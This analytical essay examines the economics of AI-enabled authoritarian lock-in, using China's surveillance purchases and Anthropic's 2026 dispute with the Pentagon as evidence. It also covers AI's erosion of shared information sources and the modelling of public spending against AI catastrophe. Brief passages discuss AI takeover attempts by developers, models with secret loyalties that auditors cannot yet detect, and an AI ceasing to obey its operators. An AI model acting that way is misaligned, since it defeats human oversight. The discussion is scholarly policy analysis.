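Suppose, with invented figures, that a ruler would pay up to $50 billion for power that nobody could take away, and that supplying the AI to secure it would cost a company $1 billion. At a price of $10 billion, the company gains $9 billion and the ruler gains $40 billion. The country's 100 million citizens would each pay $10,000 to stay free, so together they lose $1 trillion, but they are not party to the sale.

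In Coase's world without bargaining costs, the citizens would outbid the ruler by paying a little more than $500 each. In practice, many would free-ride on the others' payments. A ruler who took the money could also buy the system a year later, because no court could enforce a promise not to. The economist Daron Acemoglu described this obstacle to political bargains in 2003. A ruler who already had the system could take the citizens' money without offering anything in return. Future people could not bid, and after about 80 years they would make up almost everyone living under the regime.

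The company's owners and employees may have to live under the regime too, and many would refuse on principle to build it. Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, according to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). However, one company's refusal protects people only if the buyer can't get an adequate substitute elsewhere.

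### Facial recognition in China

China provides the best evidence on whether governments buy AI for political control and whether companies profit from supplying it. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) uses public records of unrest, government purchasing and AI companies. According to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*, the data included 9,267 instances of unrest between 2014 and 2020, drawn from a database of news reports, and nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019.

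The researchers first compared what local governments bought before and after unrest in their area. The governments bought more facial-recognition AI and more high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest. Beraja described "a strong relationship with unrest" in IEEE Spectrum's *China’s AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation*.

It was harder to tell whether the technology worked, since areas that buy more of it may differ in other ways. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but has nothing to do with policing. In areas that had already bought a lot of facial recognition, weather that normally favoured protest led to fewer protests than it did elsewhere. This is good evidence of suppression, though not as strong as an experiment would be. Areas that bought the software may also have hired more police, and news reports miss protests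 that censors hide.

The companies also benefited, producing about 49% more software in the two years after winning a contract than before, according to MIT's *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*. Some of the new software was for commercial customers, and contractors were also more likely to start exporting. Earlier research by three of the four economists suggests this is partly because police contracts give companies access to government data that they can use to improve other products. Beraja and colleagues conclude that autocracy and innovation can reinforce each other when a technology strengthens the ruler and the ruler's demand for it also leads to innovations with other uses. Spillovers usually discourage private research, but here they make repression cheaper because companies recover part of the research cost in ordinary markets.

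In a separate paper on trade, the same four economists counted 201 Chinese export deals for facial recognition and 128 American ones. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy from China, especially in years of domestic unrest, but showed no such preference for American AI. The purchases coincided with a decline in the buyers' institutions. That doesn't prove the cameras caused the decline, since a government may buy cameras and plan to weaken its courts for the same reason.

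None of this amounts to lock-in. Protests against Covid lockdowns spread to many Chinese cities in November 2022 despite years of heavy investment in surveillance, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. The data on unrest also predate modern language models, which can read messages as well as match faces. The studies show that the first steps towards lock-in are already profitable, but they cannot establish how far the process will go.

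### Anthropic's refusal

The clearest test of whether a company can resist a government's demands took place in the United States. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department told it to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

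Amodei supported the ban on fully autonomous weapons because he thought AI was not yet reliable enough for them, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be vital. He objected to surveillance because he thought the law had fallen behind the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Limiting AI to "lawful use" would therefore still permit much of the surveillance he feared.

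At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, or he would declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Anthropic refused. On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

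OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department the same day. The two companies' terms differed less in their stated aims than in how they would enforce them:

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data (added on 2 March) |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of weapons where law or department policy requires human control |
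| Enforcement | Contract only, since Anthropic can't see how the department uses the model | Filters that OpenAI runs in the cloud, and OpenAI staff with security clearance |

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) argues that the company's technical controls make its limits easier to enforce than Anthropic's. That is plausible for surveillance. The contract's limit on weapons is weaker because it depends partly on the department's own policy. OpenAI says the contract is tied to the relevant laws and policies in force when it was signed, but the two sides could still amend it.

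On 1 May the US Department of Defense announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to use their technology on classified networks "for lawful operational use" (DefenseScoop, *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, 2026). This suggests that one refusal can achieve little. If eight suppliers each had a 90% chance of refusing a request, and decided independently, there would be a 57% chance that at least one would accept.

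The courts have so far disagreed about the punishment. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views, and struck down the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She noted that the department was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority found it reasonable to worry that restricted models might shut down during military operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Lin had found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot shut down a deployed model.

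On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

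Refusing cost Anthropic its $200 million agreement and, the company says, billions of dollars in other business because of the designation. Other suppliers will have noticed. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. But the refusal also made the terms of military AI contracts a public issue. OpenAI added its stronger wording on surveillance within days, though it is unclear whether it would have done so anyway.

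Hegseth also had a serious argument. He accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations, and said that such decisions belong to the elected president and the American people rather than to "unelected tech executives". The record doesn't show that the department planned mass surveillance, and OpenAI says the department considered it illegal. But a company that can decide what an army may do holds power that voters can't easily remove. Anthropic's two bans were narrow, but another company might demand broader ones. Setting such limits through legislation would be safer.

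### Fewer developers or more

In Gan's model of the race described earlier, two competitors take fewer risks than three, so merging developers or replacing them with one public project might ease the race. It would also put the most capable AI under a single chain of command. Davidson and colleagues treat concentration as a risk both between AI projects and within them.

More developers mean more people who might attempt a takeover, but also more who could stop one. Suppose, with invented figures, that each project has a 5% chance of producing an attempt. If there is only one project and 80% of attempts succeed, the risk of a successful takeover is 4%. With five projects, the chance of at least one attempt rises to 23%. If rivals with comparable AI stop nine in ten attempts, the risk of a successful takeover falls to 2.3%. If they stop only eight in ten, it is 4.5%, higher than with one project.

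Dispersal helps only if rivals are close enough behind to stop the leader. But in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, racing is most dangerous when the lead is small. A common rule on speed could ease this conflict because it slows everyone down without merging them. A single project would need some substitute for rivals, such as a requirement that several independent institutions approve each major use of its systems.

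Markets don't disperse power automatically. Carvalho expects the cost of advanced AI to favour a few giant companies, which governments would then draw into their security services. Even a competitive market mainly protects people against a company that wants to rule. Competition helps a government with the same aim, just as it helped the Defense Department when it replaced Anthropic. An important exception is that buying from several suppliers makes it harder for a secret loyalty in one company's model to control the whole army.

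### Whether such a regime could last

AI also helps people resist. Journalists can search millions of leaked documents, dissidents can translate and spread their work, and a small opposition group can do research that once took a ministry. But the state usually controls the police, the data centres and the network, and can order AI companies to hand over customers' records. Citizens gain most from AI while their government still respects limits on its power. Once those limits are gone, the benefits may depend on models that people can run on their own computers.

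Regimes often fail from within, through corruption, bad information or quarrels among the elite. In August 1991 a group of Soviet leaders tried to seize power, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed in three days. Rulers who rely on AI could still make terrible decisions, particularly if their systems gave them the answers they wanted. The AI might also stop obeying them, which would end the dictatorship without freeing the population.

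The danger is serious even if AI only reduces these weaknesses. A regime with a 3% chance of falling each year has only a 5% chance of lasting a century. If AI cuts the annual chance to 0.3%, the regime has a 74% chance of lasting that long. The second regime isn't permanent, but several generations would spend their whole lives under it.

### What public institutions would have to supply

Legislation could limit what the state does with AI, whichever company supplies it. A law to stop agencies from buying personal data to avoid getting a warrant would settle much of the surveillance dispute. The US House of Representatives passed such a bill in 2024, but the Senate did not. Legislators also need to know what agencies are doing. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, complains that the department had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails"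 while expanding its use of AI.

Courts can strike down abuses of power, but they need time. Judge Lin's final ruling came six months after the order she struck down, and by then other suppliers had taken Anthropic's place. Courts also rely on officials and soldiers to obey their judgments, so they lose much of their power if machines controlled only by the executive replace those people.

Competition policy could block mergers that would leave one company in control of the most capable AI, though the arithmetic above shows that this should be paired with a limit on racing. Davidson and colleagues also recommend sharing frontier systems with several stakeholders and buying AI for critical government functions from several independent providers. Congress and the courts would do well to buy their own access. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to supply all three branches of government through the General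 Services Administration, an executive agency, which immediately suspended Anthropic's models on its platform for federal agencies when Trump issued his order.

The most direct way to replace soldiers who refuse unlawful orders is to use AI systems that also refuse them. Military and police systems could decline plainly unlawful orders, such as an order to arrest legislators before a vote, and report them to a court. The appeals court's worry about models that shut down in battle is a reason to define these refusals narrowly and test them in advance. Their scope should be set by law, rather than by the developer or the president, and independent auditors would have to check the systems for secret loyalties. Auditors can't yet do this reliably, so for now it would be safer to keep people in the jobs where refusal matters most.

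An AI that obeys the law offers no protection against a ruler who can rewrite the law. Constitutions make some laws hard to change, for example by requiring a supermajority, and could do the same for rules on the government's use of AI. Legislatures would have to adopt these rules while governments still depend on citizens' work and cooperation, much as Norway already had strong institutions when its oil money arrived.

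## The supply of reliable shared information

Citizens can hold a government to constitutional limits only if they find out when it breaks them. They depend on shared information to find out, meaning the reliable public knowledge in journalism, reference works and open forums. Markets undersupplied this information long before AI, because it is expensive to produce, cheap to copy and useful even to people who never read it.

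After a North Carolina newspaper investigated the state's failing probation system, the state reformed it. In *Democracy's Detectives* (2016), James Hamilton estimates that each dollar the paper spent on the investigation brought the public $287 in benefits in the first full year of reform, counting the murders that the reforms prevented. People benefited whether or not they subscribed. This was a famous success, and many investigations change nothing, but other evidence also suggests that local newspapers benefit the public. In *Financing Dies in Darkness?* (2020), Pengjie Gao, Chang Lee and Dermot Murphy found that American local governments paid 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points more to borrow after a local newspaper closed, probably because lenders expected more waste without the paper's scrutiny. On $100 million of debt, that costs taxpayers $50,000 to $110,000 a year.

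Advertising and subscriptions used to cover part of the cost of reporting. Someone who bought the paper for the football scores, or paid to advertise a used car, also helped pay for the reporter who covered the city council. Most of that advertising moved to websites, and American newspapers' advertising revenue fell from about $49 billion in 2005 to about $10 billion in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released.

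### Answers without visits

AI adds to this problem because models learn from public text and then answer questions directly. Fewer people then visit the sites that published the text, so those sites have less reason to produce more of it. For example, a hypothetical guide to renting a flat might cost $2,000 a year to keep up to date and earn 2 cents a visit from advertising. With 120,000 visits a year, it earns $2,400. If AI answers take a quarter of those visits, it earns only $1,800 and the owner stops updating it, even though more people than before may be relying on its information.

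The best evidence on the first step is a randomised experiment. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 American desktop users to install a browser extension for two weeks. For one group, the extension hid AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows with its search results, while another group saw Google as usual. Google produced a summary for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people clicked 0.61 ordinary links per search when the extension hid the summary and 0.38 when it did not. Across all searches, summaries therefore reduced clicks to websites by about ten per 100 searches. A revised version of the paper puts the reduction at 39.8%, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

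People who saw the summaries were no more satisfied with their searches. But the study measured satisfaction in a survey at the end, and someone who saves a few seconds on each search may not remember it two weeks later. Those who clicked through stayed no longer on the sites they visited, which Agarwal and Sen contrast with Google's claim that its summaries send publishers better visitors. The links inside the summaries do little to make up for the loss. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which tracked 900 American adults for a month, found that they clicked on a cited source in only about 1% of visits to pages with a summary.

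Changes in a publisher's total search traffic can have several causes. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey of premium publishers whose visits from Google search over eight weeks in mid-2025 were a median of 10% lower than a year earlier. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and that the company cut 21% of its staff. But Google didn't make AI summaries standard for American users until May 2024, so they can't explain the whole fall. Google also changes how it ranks sites, and many readers have moved to video and social media.

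### Wikipedia's readers and editors

Wikipedia allows a cleaner test because the same article often exists in several languages. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared about 500,000 English articles with their German and French versions between December 2023 and December 2024. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic came from the United States, while most German and French readers lived in countries where AI search summaries were not yet on by default. After May 2024, search visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German versions and 4.82% relative to the French, or about 100 million visits a month.

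If the whole loss came from American readers, their search visits fell by roughly 12% to 14%. The comparison can't rule out another change that affected only English readers in those months, and Google disputes the measure of referrals, according to *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026).

Human page views on Wikipedia were about 8% lower over several months of 2025 than a year earlier. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, noticed the decline after improving its bot detection. It blamed generative AI and social media in a statement that FlowingData (2025) quotes. Bots produced more than 88 billion views in 2025, according to the Pew Research Center.

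The decline also has older causes. In *Wikipedia at 25*, Henner (2026), a former chair of the foundation's board, calculates that page views fell 9% between 2016 and 2025 while the number of internet users rose 83%. New registrations fell 36% over the same period. Henner calls AI "an accelerant, not the fire" and thinks younger people are losing interest in reading encyclopedia articles at all.

Readers matter to a free encyclopedia because a few of them become editors and donors. In its draft plan for 2026–27, the Wikimedia Foundation estimates that 1.5 billion people read Wikipedia on its own sites each month, 7.7 million donate and 273,000 edit. If readership fell by 8% and both groups shrank in proportion, Wikipedia would lose about 600,000 donors and 22,000 editors. The immediate loss is probably smaller, since someone who came only to look up a date was unlikely to stay and edit. But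 the foundation expects the decline to continue. It aims to keep the fall in page views from Google below 10% by the end of December, according to The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's community newspaper.

### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

Posting has almost stopped on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) found that weekly posts fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in the six months after ChatGPT's release. The drop was 15.6% relative to four similar platforms whose users had less reason or ability to switch to ChatGPT. The published version of the study puts it at 25%, according to *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026), with the largest drops in the most widely used programming languages.

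Those figures now look small. PPC Land, citing the site's own database, reports that users asked 1.34 million questions in 2022 and 109,000 in 2025, a fall of 92%. In July 2026 they asked 1,442, less than 1% of the monthly peak in March 2014.

AI did not start the decline, since annual questions had already fallen by 39% between 2016 and 2022. Newcomers had long complained of hostile treatment. In one sample of 968 posts by new users, 49% were closed, got no response or received unexplained negative votes. This hostility may have made users leave faster once they had somewhere else to go.

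The questions that remain are harder. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) found that basic questions shrank from about 33% of the total to 7% over three years, which implies that the share of advanced ones rose from about 13% to 58%. But if those shares hold for the full counts, the number of advanced questions fell by almost 90%, from a monthly average of about 15,000 in 2022 to about 1,900 in December 2025.

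It does little harm if people stop asking in public how to sort a list, since that question has already been answered many times. The loss is greater when programmers work out a new tool's faults in private conversations with a chatbot. The company that runs the chatbot may learn from those conversations, but other people can't look up the answers.

### A model of knowledge collapse

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, build a model in which the loop can end with no shared knowledge at all. Each person makes a decision that depends on general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and on knowledge of the particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. Knowledge of the case is useless without general knowledge. People who study their own case also produce a little general knowledge, which the community pools, but each contribution is so small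 that nobody considers it when deciding how hard to work. AI gives advice about the particular case, so people make less effort, and in the basic model it adds nothing to general knowledge.

The stock of general knowledge changes from one period to the next as follows:

1/Xₜ₊₁ = 1/(Xₜ + c × Eₜ) + d

Here Xₜ is the stock in period t, Eₜ is everyone's combined effort, c is the general knowledge that a unit of effort produces, and d measures how quickly changes in the world make old knowledge obsolete. If d is 0.1, contributions (c × Eₜ) of 5 per period keep the stock at 5. If AI reduces contributions to 1, the stock falls to 3.75 in the next period and eventually to 2.7. In the model it would fall further, because people with less general knowledge gain less from studying their own case and so make even less effort.

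Whether the fall in knowledge stops depends on the elasticity of effort, which measures how strongly effort responds to its reward. The critical value is 4, at which a 10% smaller reward cuts effort by about 34%. When very little knowledge is left, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to the square of the stock, while the effort people choose is proportional to the stock raised to half the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 4, chosen effort therefore shrinks faster than needed effort, and the remaining knowledge disappears.

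Below 4, more accurate AI reduces general knowledge but never eliminates it. Above 4, a community keeps its general knowledge only if it starts above a tipping point, and otherwise loses all of it. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy the community loses all its general knowledge however much it starts with.

Long-run welfare therefore rises with the accuracy of advice only up to a point and then falls, because further improvements in advice help less and less while the loss of general knowledge does more harm. The best level of accuracy can be close to the level that causes collapse. For a community that is extremely good at pooling knowledge, it is a fraction 1/(1 + 1/ε) of that level, where ε is the elasticity. With an elasticity of 5, the fraction is 83%.

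Acemoglu and colleagues would have a regulator make the AI's advice less precise. If knowledge had already fallen too far, the policy would begin with a temporary moratorium on agentic AI, as the MIT Stone Center describes it. It's hard to imagine a government ordering a medical system to give worse advice, and *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) calls the remedy politically infeasible. Better pooling of human knowledge is a more practical remedy. In the model, it always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely.

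*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* also objects that nobody has measured the elasticity on which the result depends. Four is high compared with estimates of how working hours respond to pay, which are usually below 1, although unpaid posting on a forum may respond much more. Another objection is that AI can create general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues show that if it does, knowledge falls to a low level instead of zero. This objection is strongest in mathematics, where computers can check what AI produces, and weakest for events that somebody has to witness. Robbins points out in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model has no overlapping generations, and so no older people to pass on what they know. The model is therefore better evidence that AI can reduce shared knowledge than that AI will destroy it.

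### Models trained on their own output

AI models may also deteriorate as the web fills with text from earlier models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024) by training a series of language models, each on text from the one before. Rare content disappeared first, and later models produced nonsense. Sampling explains part of this. If 1 in 200 sentences mentions a rare disease, a sample of 100 sentences has a 61% chance of leaving it out, and a model trained only on that sample can't pass it on. The damage was much smaller when the researchers kept 10% of the original human text in each round.

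In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared two ways of training on synthetic data over many rounds, one that replaces the old data each round and one that keeps it and adds the new data. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data makes the error after n rounds n times the error after the first. Keeping the old data limits the error to about 1.64 times the first error, however many rounds follow. But Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues showed in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) that, in some theoretical settings, a model can stop improving as its training set grows even if only 1% of the data is poor synthetic data.

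Developers have a strong commercial reason to keep bad data out of training, because it makes their products worse. They can filter what they collect, keep archives of older text, and use synthetic data where a computer can check the answers. But an archive from 2022 doesn't include what a city council decided last week, and a developer has much less reason to pay for reporting on it if rivals can copy that reporting.

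AI output also affects later training indirectly, because people learn from AI and then write the text that trains the next model. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, find that if such a system updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves what people learn. Systems trained on local or topic-specific data improve learning, which is an argument against everyone relying on one global model.

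### Cheap deception and lost trust

Reliable information also loses value when people can't tell it from false information. Suppose, hypothetically, that residents act on flood warnings as long as at least 90% are genuine. With 1,000 genuine warnings and 50 fakes, 95% are genuine, so people respond. Another 100 fakes lower the share to 87%, and people start to ignore the genuine warnings too. Each fake earns its sender a few clicks or a fraudulent payment and lowers the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so no sender has a reason to consider the lost trust. AI makes the problem worse by making fakes cheaper to produce.

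The text need not be false or malicious. Worthless bug reports that took almost no effort to submit overwhelmed the curl project and used up hours of its volunteers' time.

Distrust can also benefit people who have something to hide. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran experiments with more than 15,000 Americans and found that politicians could regain support by dismissing true written reports of a scandal as misinformation. The tactic did not work against video, but that may change as people get used to convincing fakes.

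Some researchers think these fears are exaggerated. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023) that falsehoods were already plentiful and easy to produce, and that demand for them, which AI does little to change, limits their spread. Distrust may even help good publishers. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (2025), Filipe Campante and colleagues showed readers of a German newspaper how hard it is to recognise AI-made images. The readers' trust in news fell, but they visited the newspaper's website slightly more often and were less likely to cancel their subscriptions. This gives a trusted newspaper a private reward for accuracy, but that accuracy doesn't protect people who can't afford to subscribe.

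Provenance labels are meant to restore trust by recording where a picture or text came from. The European Union's AI Act requires AI providers to mark synthetic output in a form that machines can detect, and China has required labels since September 2025. But fraudsters can remove the labels or use a model that never adds them, and labelling only some fakes could make the rest more convincing. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found a similar effect in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), where warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe false headlines without warnings. Having cameras and publishers sign genuine material is probably more useful, because the people who produce it want it to be recognised.

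### AI that checks and spreads knowledge

AI can also make reliable information easier to use. *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, reports experiments in which 2,190 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot that argued against it. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker judged 99% of a sample of the chatbot's claims to be true. A chatbot with the opposite instructions might spread falsehoods just as persistently. Fact-checking by AI also doesn't always help. In another 2024 experiment, by Matthew DeVerna and colleagues, a version of ChatGPT that made more mistakes than current models still correctly identified most false headlines, but readers who saw its verdicts got no better on average at telling true headlines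 from false ones.

Access has also improved. The Wikimedia Foundation estimates that about 5 billion people consume Wikipedia's content, more than three times the number who read it on its own sites. Swahili has about 100 million speakers but only 80,000 Wikipedia articles, by Henner's count, so a model that can explain English articles in Swahili gives those speakers far more information than they had. So a fall in visits doesn't mean that people know less. But human and AI fact-checkers need a reliable record to check claims against, and someone still has to fund it.

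### Who would get paid

| Remedy | Who pays | Who gets paid | What remains unfunded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing deals | AI companies that choose to | Owners of large collections of text | Small outlets and freely licensed work |
| Charges for crawling | Companies whose crawlers obey the rules | Sites that can block crawlers | Costly reporting that others repeat |
| Compulsory bargaining | Companies named by law | Publishers that qualify | Forums, reference works and many newcomers |
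| Levies | Every company in the taxed group | Whoever the fund's rules favour | Whatever those rules leave out |
| Public media | Taxpayers or licence-fee payers | Broadcasters and reporters with public contracts | Work that politicians refuse to fund |
| Provenance labels | Developers and publishers, through compliance costs | Nobody | All production of new information |

Licensing brings in substantial revenue, but less than advertising does. In one quarter, Reddit earned $36 million from data licensing and $549 million from advertising, PPC Land reports. Agarwal and Sen note that small publishers lack the bargaining power to get licensing deals, and that a payment doesn't replace the subscribers a publisher might have won from visits. The British competition authority has proposed letting publishers opt out of summaries, but Agarwal and Sen doubt this would bring visitors back, because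 Google can still summarise other sites. Stack Overflow and Wikipedia have less to sell because their licences already let anyone reuse the text. Wikipedia instead charges companies for fast, well-organised access, much as ports collected money for lighthouses.

Since July 2025 the internet company Cloudflare has offered websites a way to charge AI crawlers for each page. Suppose a local reporter costs $60,000 a year and writes 200 stories, and ten AI companies each fetch every story once. Each company would have to pay $30 a story to cover the reporter's pay. An AI company would rather get the facts free from a site that had rewritten the story, since copyright protects the wording and not the facts. High charges would also shut out researchers, archives and small developers, though providing them with another copy costs almost nothing.

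Compulsory bargaining gives publishers more power, but a company can often avoid it by no longer carrying news. Australia's 2021 code led Google and Meta to sign deals with publishers, but Meta announced in 2024 that it would not renew its deals. When Canada passed a similar law, Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, while Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram. Spanish publishers lost traffic when Google News became unavailable in Spain, according to research that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite. An AI company would find it harder to give up all recent information, but it could do without any single small publisher.

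A levy on all large AI companies would be harder to avoid because it doesn't depend on whose text they use. Germany has long charged a levy on recording equipment and passed the money to authors and performers through collecting societies. The money would be hard to divide fairly. Paying publishers by page views rewards sensational stories and ignores the benefits of reporting to people who never read it. A committee that judges quality may favour established publishers or those close to the government.

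Public media can pay for reporting that has few readers but large benefits. The BBC funds about 165 reporters who work for local news organisations in Britain and cover councils and other public bodies, and other outlets in the scheme can use their stories. However, politicians control the budget and can cut it. In July 2025 the US Congress cancelled $1.1 billion it had already approved for public broadcasting. Long-term funding through an independent body would reduce the risk of such cuts, though a determined legislature could still undo the arrangement. If that body also required the reporting to be freely licensed, AI systems could spread it widely without threatening reporters' pay, which would no longer depend on website visits.

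## How much public spending could be justified

Governments have no record of past results for judging spending on work that might prevent an AI catastrophe, unlike a fund for local reporting, which can look at the investigations it has paid for. They can still estimate how much people would pay to avoid the risk and compare that with the cost of reducing it.

### What it is worth to avoid a 1% risk

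American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. They base the figure on what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. If a thousand people would each pay $10,000 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 risk of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person.

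Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applies this to AI. The $100,000 is more than annual US GDP per person, which is about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, and Jones concludes that spending about 5% of GDP a year could be justified. This is close to the most that anyone should pay to remove the whole risk. Removing a tenth of it would be worth a tenth as much. The calculation counts only people now alive.

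The same figures give a break-even point for a programme of any size. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so a $1 billion programme breaks even if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by 1 in 3.4 million. One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school. To break even, ten years of spending at that rate would have to lower the chance by about 0.09 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.91%.

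### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones's main precedent is the pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so he suggests a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile. Most of the 4% was output lost because people stayed at home, and little of it was government spending. By that standard, the benefits people forgo when AI develops more slowly also count as spending on safety.

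At $10 million a life, losing 4% of GDP for a year was worthwhile if it prevented about 116,000 deaths. In an earlier paper, Jones, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow estimated that Americans would have given up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether.

Jones accepts that the analogy is limited, since the pandemic was fairly short and there is little reason to think that 4% was the right amount. People could also see Covid's victims, and knew that staying at home would mean fewer of them. Although the pandemic is good evidence that a society will make large sacrifices to avoid a visible danger, it provides no evidence that money can reduce the risk from AI.

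### Jones's model

How well the money works is therefore the most important part of Jones's full model. A society faces a single danger of extinction some years from now and decides what share of its income to spend on reducing it until then. The best share satisfies:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income to spend, δ is the chance of extinction, and η is the percentage by which that chance falls when spending rises by 1%. V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. Americans each consume about $56,000 a year, so V is about 180 for a life valued at $10 million. With η at 0.01 and δ at 1%, the right-hand side is 1.8%, which Jones treats as a cautious estimate of the share of GDP to spend.

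Further spending achieves less and less, which the model represents as follows:

δ(s) = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^(T × s)]

The risk without any spending is δ₀, and φ is the share of it that spending could remove. T is the number of years until the danger arrives. The effectiveness of spending is ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate. In Jones's baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, and T is ten years. Spending a year's GDP then cuts the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second year's GDP cuts it to 0.625%.

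For this baseline, Jones calculates that the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. To allow for uncertainty, he also ran 10 million simulations in which the initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0% to 100%, ξ from 0% to 99%, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and T from 5 to 20 years. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. The average rose to 20.7% when the initial risk could be as high as 10%, and to 18.4% when Jones kept the original range but also counted a future population as large as today's.

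In 33% of the original simulations, the best amount to spend was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did too little to reduce it. Lowering the assumed baseline risk from 1% to 0.1% is enough to produce this result.

### A mismatch in the units

The model's percentages are too high for the values that go into it. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost 158% of one year's GDP and remove two-thirds of the removable risk. Jones calculates that eliminating all of that risk would be worth only 60% of a year's GDP, after allowing for discounting and for people being ten years older when the danger arrives.

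The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model measures income in ten-year periods but sets the value of life at 180, which is a figure in single years. In ten-year periods, it should be 18. The same correction reduces the cautious estimate of 1.8% of GDP to 0.18%, or about $56 billion a year.

With a ten-year period, correcting the mismatch has the same effect on the best share as dividing the risk by ten. Each row of the table therefore shows both the risk used in Jones's model and the risk that would justify the same spending in consistent units.

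| Risk in Jones's model | Risk in consistent units | Best share of GDP if money can remove 20% of the risk | If it can remove 50% | If it can remove 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 0% | 8.3% | 13.4% |
| 1% | 10% | 5.9% | 15.8% | 20.8% |
| 2% | 20% | 13.4% | 23.2% | 28.1% |

The results for Jones's 1% risk, and those in the 50% column, are his own. The others follow from his equations.

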